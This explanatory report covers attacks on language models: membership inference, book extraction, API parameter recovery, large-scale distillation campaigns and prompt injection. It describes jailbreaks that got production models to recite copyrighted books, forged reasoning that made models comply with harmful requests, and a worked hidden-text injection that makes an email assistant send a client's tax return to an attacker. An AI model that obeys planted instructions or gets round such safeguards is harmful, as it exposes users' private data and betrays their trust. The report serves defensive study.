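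Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether the poor results in fair tests were due to weak attacks or to the models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models in each attack. When they trained the targets in the usual way, with one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter, the likelihood-ratio attack beat guessing, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend as the models grew.

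The attack worked better when models trained on the same data more than once. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 when the team trained it twice on half the data. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Larger models were also more vulnerable when the amount of training data stayed fixed. Commercial models are much larger than any of these, so it's unclear from this study how well the attack would work on them. Few attackers could afford to train the reference models, though.

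*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) avoids that cost by attacking the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from frequent strings in a sample of training text, and many publish it so that customers can check their bills. Unusual entries are clues to the source. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, include "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.771 on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. It identifies whole datasets but can't tell whether the training data included a particular person's record.

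### Attacks on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning data is less protected than pretraining data because the datasets are small and developers often train on them several times. The attacker may also get a good reference model for free, since the model from before fine-tuning was not trained on the private records.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack based on this comparison. The attack uses only positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. For each position, it calculates how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token, and it divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. Training barely changes predictions that are already right, but it raises the probability of correct tokens that the model had rated unlikely.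 In members, this increase is detectable even where the model still predicts the wrong token.

The team compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. All the models trained on the same collection of news articles. The last column shows the result of the Bayes calculation above, again assuming that 10% of candidates are members.

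| Model | Fine-tuning | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 82.6% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | LoRA | 1.5% | 14% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 98.6% | 92% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 7.7% | 46% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 99.0% | 92% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 17.6% | 66% |

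LoRA greatly reduced the leak, but less so in the larger models. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, so other settings might leak more or less.

Results also vary between attacks and datasets. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares losses over short runs of tokens, because a few extreme tokens can distort an average over the whole text. Across eleven datasets, this attack averaged a true-positive rate of 14.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

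Both attacks need the probability of every token in the record. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned open model can calculate these, and Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common program for serving models, can return them on request. Withholding them isn't a complete defence, because *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used only a model's answers. It turned each record into four multiple-choice questions and flagged the record if the model answered at least two correctly. The average AUC was 0.873 across six fine-tuned models, and 0.815 on synthetic medical records. With four options per question, random guessing would get at least two right about 26% of the time, so an attacker who wanted few false alarms would need a stricter rule or more questions.

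### Can membership inference prove that a model used someone's data?

Authors and publishers who suspect that a developer trained a model on their work want to prove it in court. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference can't give them reliable evidence, because nobody outside the company can establish the false-positive rate. That rate is the chance that the test would give an equally strong result if the model had been trained without the work. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the work, using data and methods that the developer keeps secret.

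Testing the attack on other texts is not a reliable way to estimate its false-positive rate for a particular article. Suppose half of the models trained without a disputed article would still have a low loss on it, but all of them would have a high loss on other unseen articles. A test on those other articles would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for the disputed article is 50%. Unpublished drafts are also a poor comparison, because people quote published articles, and a model can learn phrases from the quotations without training on the articles themselves.

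Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner plants before publication. For example, a news site might add a random nine-digit number to an article and later rank it against all the other possible numbers by the model's loss. If the model never saw the real number, each rank is equally likely, so the chance that it is among the k lowest of N possibilities is at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers, it would rank among the lowest 1,000 by luck at most once in a million times. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, which works on a similar principle. Both require the owner to plan ahead. The third is a long passage extracted from the model, since the model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

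Tests can show how long a matching passage must be to count as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its cut-off date and 5,000 from after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with the exact words. With 10-token continuations, it did so for 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about 24% of the apparent extraction reflected predictable wording. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

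This test uses later texts for comparison, a practice Zhang and colleagues criticise. Cooper and colleagues accept that their false-positive rate is only as reliable as the match between the two sets. For long passages, though, the gap is probably too wide for a modest mismatch to explain.

### Extraction of long texts

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely a model was to reproduce the next 50 tokens of a passage exactly. This probability is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The team counted anything above 0.1% as extraction. They tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised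 little of most books. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and it generated an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel from the book's first few words.

Text can also leave clear traces in a model's weights and still be hard to extract. The 2026 study compared Llama's probabilities for books in its training data with those for later books by the same authors. By that measure, Llama had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts. Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap in their small models. Of the 1,000 texts that their membership attack flagged with the highest confidence, 713 were in the training data, yet even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

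Commercial models have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the team first had to use a jailbreak that tries many random variations of the request. In single runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered the following shares, counting only long, nearly exact passages:

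| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank the models' overall safety. Newer models have since replaced all four, but memorisation has continued. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

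Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it learned much earlier. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books excluded from the fine-tuning data. Some outputs matched more than 460 consecutive words of those books. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels, or on Virginia Woolf's, made models reproduce text by unrelated authors, while training on synthetic stories had little effect.

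Liu and colleagues also report that their models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes this figure because it counts every match of five words or more, collected from 100 attempts per excerpt. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries could also have given away some of the wording. Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of this criticism. In the tests on unrelated authors, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But the long runs are genuine, as Cooper agrees, and in GPT-4o's output they covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

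Famous books are an easy target for extraction because copies and quotations appear all over the web, and models memorise repeated text more readily. A private letter that appears once in the pretraining data is much less exposed. The same letter is at greater risk in a small fine-tuning set that the developer trains the model on several times.

### Differential privacy

An experiment can measure only the attacks that someone has thought of. Differential privacy limits all of them, including future ones. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

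Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

To apply this to membership inference, let D be the dataset with the record and D′ the one without it, and let S be all the models for which the attack answers yes. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

δ is normally tiny. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate above about 2.7%. With ε = 2, the limit is about 7.4%. Once ε exceeds about 4.6, the limit passes 100% and guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a patient appears in ten letters and each letter counts as a record, the ε for the patient is ten times as large.

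Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how far any one example can move the weights in a gradient step and then adding random noise. The noise hides individual records but makes the model worse. Hallinan and colleagues note that this loss of quality can be too great, and that most companies instead test their models with membership inference attacks.

Google's *VaultGemma*, released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained entirely with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and its developers acknowledge that it lags behind comparable models trained without this protection. A common alternative is to apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data, such as a clinic's patient records, but not the pretraining data. In the pop-quiz experiments, defences of this kind weakened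 the attack without stopping it. This is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which limits leaks but doesn't rule them out.

### Which risks grow with deployment

As a provider gains customers, more people might attempt membership inference, each with different records to test. The model's weights don't change, so the attack's true-positive rate for a given pretraining record stays the same. More customers add less to the risk of extraction, because extracting a text again does little extra harm once someone has extracted and published it. Wider access to fine-tuning services matters more, since it lets customers bypass the safeguards that stop a model from outputting memorised text.

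The risk to private records grows mainly with the number of fine-tuned models. Each new model can expose another set of private records under the conditions in which membership inference works best. If m models are each trained on r private records, and attackers test a fraction t of those records, they will correctly identify about m × r × t × TPR members, where TPR is the true-positive rate. Doubling the number of models doubles this total even if no individual model becomes easier to attack. As attackers test more people who were never in the data, they also wrongly identify more of them as members.

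The fraction t depends heavily on who can query the model. If an accounting firm fine-tunes a model on client letters and keeps it behind a staff login, few outsiders can query it. If the firm puts the same model in a chat window on its website, anyone can, although they may see only text, not probabilities. The firm could also leave the letters out of training and let the assistant retrieve them when needed. The weights would then contain nothing from the letters, but the letters could still leak through prompt injection or stored conversation logs.

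## Model extraction through public interfaces

An attacker with ordinary customer access can try to extract a model by calculating some of its weights exactly (parameter recovery) or by training another model to imitate its answers. Researchers have recovered one layer of a commercial model. Imitation is much more common, and US companies and agencies say that Chinese AI companies used it on a huge scale in 2026.

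### Recovery, imitation and theft

In model extraction, the weights file never leaves the provider's servers. Someone who breaks into those servers and copies the file gets the whole model without querying it, but that is ordinary data theft.

Imitation relies on distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so distillation alone is not evidence of wrongdoing.

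Suppose an accounting firm pays to have a provider's model sort 20,000 client emails by topic, then trains a small model on the answers to take over the sorting. The firm has copied one narrow ability using the same steps as an attacker, but it used its own account and hid nothing. If the provider's terms allow customers to train models on its outputs, this isn't an attack. If the terms forbid it, the firm has broken a contract, but its conduct is still far from the covert, unauthorised, industrial-scale campaigns that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls illicit distillation.

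### Recovering the last layer

The last layer of a language model is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score, or logit:

z = W · g

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. Meta's first Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but hidden vectors of only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

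A toy model might have two hidden numbers, a and b, and a vocabulary of four words. The attacker sends three prompts, for which (a, b) happens to be (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1):

| Word | Score set by W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| no | b | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| maybe | a + b | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| never | a − b | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker sees only the last three columns. Four scores could vary in four independent ways, but the column for prompt 3 equals twice the column for prompt 1 minus the column for prompt 2. Every further output will be a combination of those two columns, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden size is two. In general, the attacker collects many outputs as the columns of a matrix Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the unseen hidden vectors. The rank of Q, which is the number of independent columns, can't exceed the hidden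 size h, and it reaches h once the prompts are varied enough.

The columns for prompts 1 and 2 also reveal the last layer up to a linear transformation. Together they equal W · G, where the columns of G are the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3). The attacker doesn't know G and can't work it out from the outputs, because a model with last layer W · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ · g would produce the same scores.

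Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of others. The attacker instead calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looks for where they drop sharply to almost zero. On an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, this method gave an estimate of 2,047.

In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities only for the five likeliest tokens. But it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the score of any token they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice, R. If y is a token's reported log-probability, the original score of a boosted token i relative to R is

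z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

The team repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary to get the full output for one prompt, then did the same for enough prompts to recover the last layer.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The researchers also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the last layers of those two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

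Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered much the same attack. They measured GPT-3.5-turbo's hidden size as between 4,600 and 4,650, but put the true figure at about 4,096 because designers usually use powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. However, Carlini and colleagues found that another OpenAI model, babbage-002, has a hidden size of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

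In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the attack costs about ten times as much when customers can't use logit bias and log-probabilities together. Finlayson and colleagues point out that removing logit bias would stop the attack, but customers use logit bias to block unwanted words and control a model's output.

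The attack recovers only the last layer. Earlier layers include non-linear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past them. The hidden size gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, but the last layer alone is not enough to run the model. Finlayson and colleagues think honest customers gain more from the method than providers lose, because the set of possible outputs is a signature that can reveal when a provider has changed its model.

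Returning probabilities also risks revealing details of the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the scores of the top 20 tokens were enough to predict, better than chance, details that the question had not asked about.

### How imitation works

An imitator doesn't need to know anything about the target's weights, and the student can have a completely different design. A typical campaign has five steps:

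1. Choose an ability, such as fixing software bugs, and collect thousands of tasks that require it.
2. Send the tasks to the target and save its answers, including its reasoning if possible.
3. Remove bad answers, for instance by running the code or having a model grade it.
4. Fine-tune the student so that it assigns the saved answers a higher probability.
5. Test the student and collect more answers where it is still weak.

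The target can also score the student's answers. The student generates several answers to a task, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored highest.

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured how much small models improve when trained on a larger model's answers. The larger model was Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters. Training on its answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 43.6% to 73.4%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B's from 23.7% to 73.2%. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.7% to 72.0%. Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from learning the expected answer format, since the models tested on it were base models with no training as assistants.

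### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

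In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the letter counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba had passed 151 million. Its September account covers seven companies:

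| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given; bought transcripts from data vendors |
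| MiniMax | Not given | Not given; ran its own reseller through a shell company |

The totals cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the campaigns. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot if its campaign lasted the full three months. Not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

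Several of the companies wanted Claude's reasoning, which the API normally summarises or replaces with a coded reference. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references and had Claude turn them back into text in a new session.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. The forwarded requests included internal company code and working login credentials, so people who had never chosen to use Claude had their data exposed to another company.

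On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

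Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August of that year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Either the dates are wrong or the list includes models used to train later versions.

### The replies, and how much the copying helped

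None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

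A day after the advisory, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is often legitimate, so defending the technique doesn't rebut the narrower charge that the companies used false accounts.

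Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US company, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data for one of its own models. These cases affect whether the complaint is fair more than whether it is true. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on chip sales to China, but its account gives specific dates, methods and volumes, and OpenAI has made similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter of 12 February to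 a committee of Congress, which describes Chinese firms getting around access restrictions through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

It is much less clear how much the copied answers improved the rival models. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. But scale shows only how much the companies wanted the data. Klein, an Anthropic representative, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial" but that Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic also reports that its own research improved a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

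Outside estimates of distillation's contribution are scarce, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify its role in China's AI sector. The best test would be to train the same large model with and without the copied answers, which outsiders can't do. Diao and colleagues found that distillation can greatly improve a small model at a particular task, but their results don't show how much it adds to a leading model whose developer already has plenty of data and expertise.

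### Detecting and discouraging imitation

Single requests in an imitation campaign often look innocent, so monitoring systems examine many requests together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, convert each query into a vector that represents its meaning. They then compare a batch of 1,500 queries with normal traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

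MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within normal traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The detector's result is close to zero when a batch of queries resembles normal traffic. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches. It caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries, 93.7% of batches with 10% attack queries and 59.0% of those with 5%. Even with this low false-alarm rate, a large provider receiving 150 million queries a day, or 100,000 batches, would have about 300 false alarms to handle daily.

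The attack queries in this test came from published research methods, and many were based on Wikipedia text or standard question sets. Real campaigns may be harder to spot. Anthropic says Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations to Claude. Those queries would look much more like ordinary traffic.

A provider can also make the answers less useful to an imitator. The joint advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected imitators. Watermarking the answers only helps the provider recognise a copy later. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) compared such defences with their own decoy system, which looks for signs of extraction, such as long runs of requests for definitions. It then adds mentions of obscure but true facts, such as obsolete medical theories, to its answers. Attack software that bases its next questions on earlier answers wastes queries on these topics.

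The researchers gave an imitator 500 queries to GPT-4.1 and measured how often the copy agreed with it on five medical, financial and legal tests:

| Defence | Average agreement with the target | Accuracy lost by honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0% |
| Altered answers | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| Watermark | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Query monitoring (an older method) | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| Decoys | 37.8% | 0% |

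Altering the answers reduced accuracy for honest users more than it reduced the imitator's agreement, and on one financial test agreement rose from 28.4% to 33.7%. Decoys worked better, and the system flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions. But the system's suspicion score builds up over a session. On medical questions, decoys reduced agreement by 8.2 percentage points when the attacker used one session, but by only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4, when the attacker split the queries among 20 sessions. The campaigns that Anthropic describes used thousands of accounts, so those attackers could have split their queries among far more sessions.

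Diao and colleagues designed a defence against attackers who use many accounts. A model normally chooses among likely tokens at random, independently for each answer, so similar questions produce varied answers. Under their scheme, the provider uses the same random numbers when different accounts ask similar questions. A person with one account still gets independent answers, but an attacker with many accounts gets near-duplicates. In the simplest case, K accounts that each send T queries produce only T different answers instead of K × T. The theoretical bound on the error of the attacker's copied model then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), so with 50 accounts the bound is about seven times as large as it would be without the defence.

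In practice, the defence had a smaller effect. Llama's gain on GSM8K fell from 29.8 to 19.1 percentage points, and across all the language tests the student models kept between 56% and 81% of their improvement. An imitator could also weaken the defence by sending all similar questions through one account. Researchers who legitimately test a model from many accounts would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access.

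Anthropic's defenses against model extraction include traffic classifiers, summaries in place of full reasoning, and identity checks for suspicious accounts, but it doesn't report how often they work. When it banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

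### How deployment affects extraction

The risk of parameter recovery depends on what the API returns. The number of customers makes little difference to that risk, because an attacker needs only one account. Imitating a model requires many useful answers, which a provider can't withhold without failing its paying customers.

As more people use a model, someone trying to copy it can hide their traffic more easily. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A legitimate customer whose agent calls the model dozens of times per task could easily exceed that.

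Resellers and routing services give imitators more ways to access a model, and an imitator may not have to query it at all. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes how resellers record their users' requests and sell the logs as training data. The provider can't detect this copying from its traffic, because the queries come from legitimate users who only want the answers.

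## Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker only needs someone else's AI system to read text that contains instructions. The attacker does not have to query the system, as they would to copy a model or test what it was trained on.

Simon Willison, a software developer, named the attack in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues described its indirect form in 2023.

### Jailbreaks, poisoning and SQL injection

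In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, and the target is the model's own training to refuse certain requests. Prompt injection targets the instructions that an operator or user has given. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, describe the context of an application as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data, such as emails, web pages and the results of tools. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. In an injection, the attacker adds a text x to the context, the model treats x as an instruction with high authority, and its response breaks the rules in s or defeats the purpose of u. The injection is indirect if x is in d and direct if x is in u.

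A customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has carried out a direct injection. This breaks the shop's rules but none of the model's own restrictions, so it isn't a jailbreak. Tricking a model that has no system prompt into giving a forbidden answer is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. If a stranger's web page makes a browsing assistant write forbidden material, the attack is both an injection and a jailbreak.

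In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reserves the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted content, and uses "jailbreaking" for cases where users trick a model directly. The victim of indirect prompt injection is the user, but Willison argues that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking ignore it because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor.

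Unlike poisoned training data, an injected instruction works only while it is in the model's context. If an accounting firm deletes a malicious email before its AI assistant reads it, the attack fails.

In older software, the closest equivalent to prompt injection is SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the text from the form separate from the command, so the database never runs that text, whatever it contains.

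Language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that comparing the two gives security staff false hope of a complete fix. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects the risk from language models to remain.

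### A note telling AI readers not to summarise

The owner of a recipe site could hide a line in a page telling AI systems not to summarise the page. If a visitor then asks an assistant for a summary, the assistant might read the line and refuse.

The hidden line fits the definition of prompt injection in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which is instructions in external content meant to make a model do something the user didn't ask for. The visitor asked for a summary, and the line was meant to make the model refuse. Damianakis and Psounis also report that AI companies rank the sources of text in a model's context and put web pages in the lowest tier, with no authority to give instructions. The owner has therefore attempted a mild prompt injection.

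The owner may have a good reason to object, such as lost advertising income when nobody visits the page, and perhaps a legal right to do so. But a complaint against the visitor doesn't give the owner authority over the visitor's assistant. The definition of prompt injection depends on whose instructions the system should follow, so an injection can be well meant. If the hidden line requested the visitor's email address instead, it would be an injection for the same reason, and only the harm would differ.

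The assistant could instead tell the visitor that the owner objects to AI summaries, and let the visitor decide. The injection would then have failed, because the assistant would have used the note only as information. If the assistant's operator had instructed it to honour such notes, there would be no injection, because the assistant would be following the operator's instructions when it refused.

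A visible request to all readers not to reproduce the recipes is harder to call an attack, because the owner has not tried to hide it from the visitor. An assistant that silently obeyed it would still be making the same mistake.

### One stream of text

The program that runs an assistant labels each part of the context as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. The provider trains the model to give these sources different authority. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the context, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

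A model has only a tendency, learned in training, to follow some parts of the text and not others. No separate code checks which sentences it treats as instructions. An operating system, by contrast, has separate code that checks each request to open a file, so it refuses a program without permission every time.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models identify where a text came from. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the label.

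The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The conversation included passages of the model's reasoning. With the correct labels, the probe gave these passages an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model's internal representation of the passages depended on their style and hardly at all on the labels.

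The style of a prompt also affected whether models complied with harmful requests. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written to sound like the target model's own, to harmful requests, and models often complied even when the argument was absurd. When the researchers had another model rephrase the forgeries to remove that style but keep the argument, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 61% to 10%.

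The evidence for ordinary injections is a correlation. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the probe measured the least confusion about the text's source to 70% when it measured the most. This fits the theory that planted text works when it sounds like the user, but the same texts may have been persuasive for other reasons. Training can make such mistakes much rarer, but it doesn't add a separate check to prevent them.

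### An attack on the email assistant

An attack on the accounting firm's assistant, which can read client files and send email, might have four stages:

1. **Planting.** The attacker emails the firm, posing as a possible new client. Below an ordinary question about fees is a paragraph in white text on a white background. It describes a fictitious records check and directs that a client's latest tax return be sent to an outside address.
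2. **Reading.** Nothing happens until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's new enquiries. The search then adds the attacker's email to the context, including the white text.
3. **Hijacking.** The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and outputs a command to fetch Mr Harlow's return. The firm's program runs the command, because the assistant has permission to read client files.
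4. **Sending.** The model outputs a command to email the return to the attacker, or to open a web address with figures from the return written into it.

The last method works because a browser sends a website the full address of the page it requests, and the site usually records that address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that loading an image or previewing a link can send data in the same way without the user noticing. The employee in the example might see only a normal summary of enquiries.

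The attack fails if any stage fails. If the email appeared in one search in 20, and the model followed the planted paragraph one time in 50, at most one search in 1,000 would leak anything. Attackers can raise the first rate by mentioning topics employees often search for, and the second by making the request sound like normal business.

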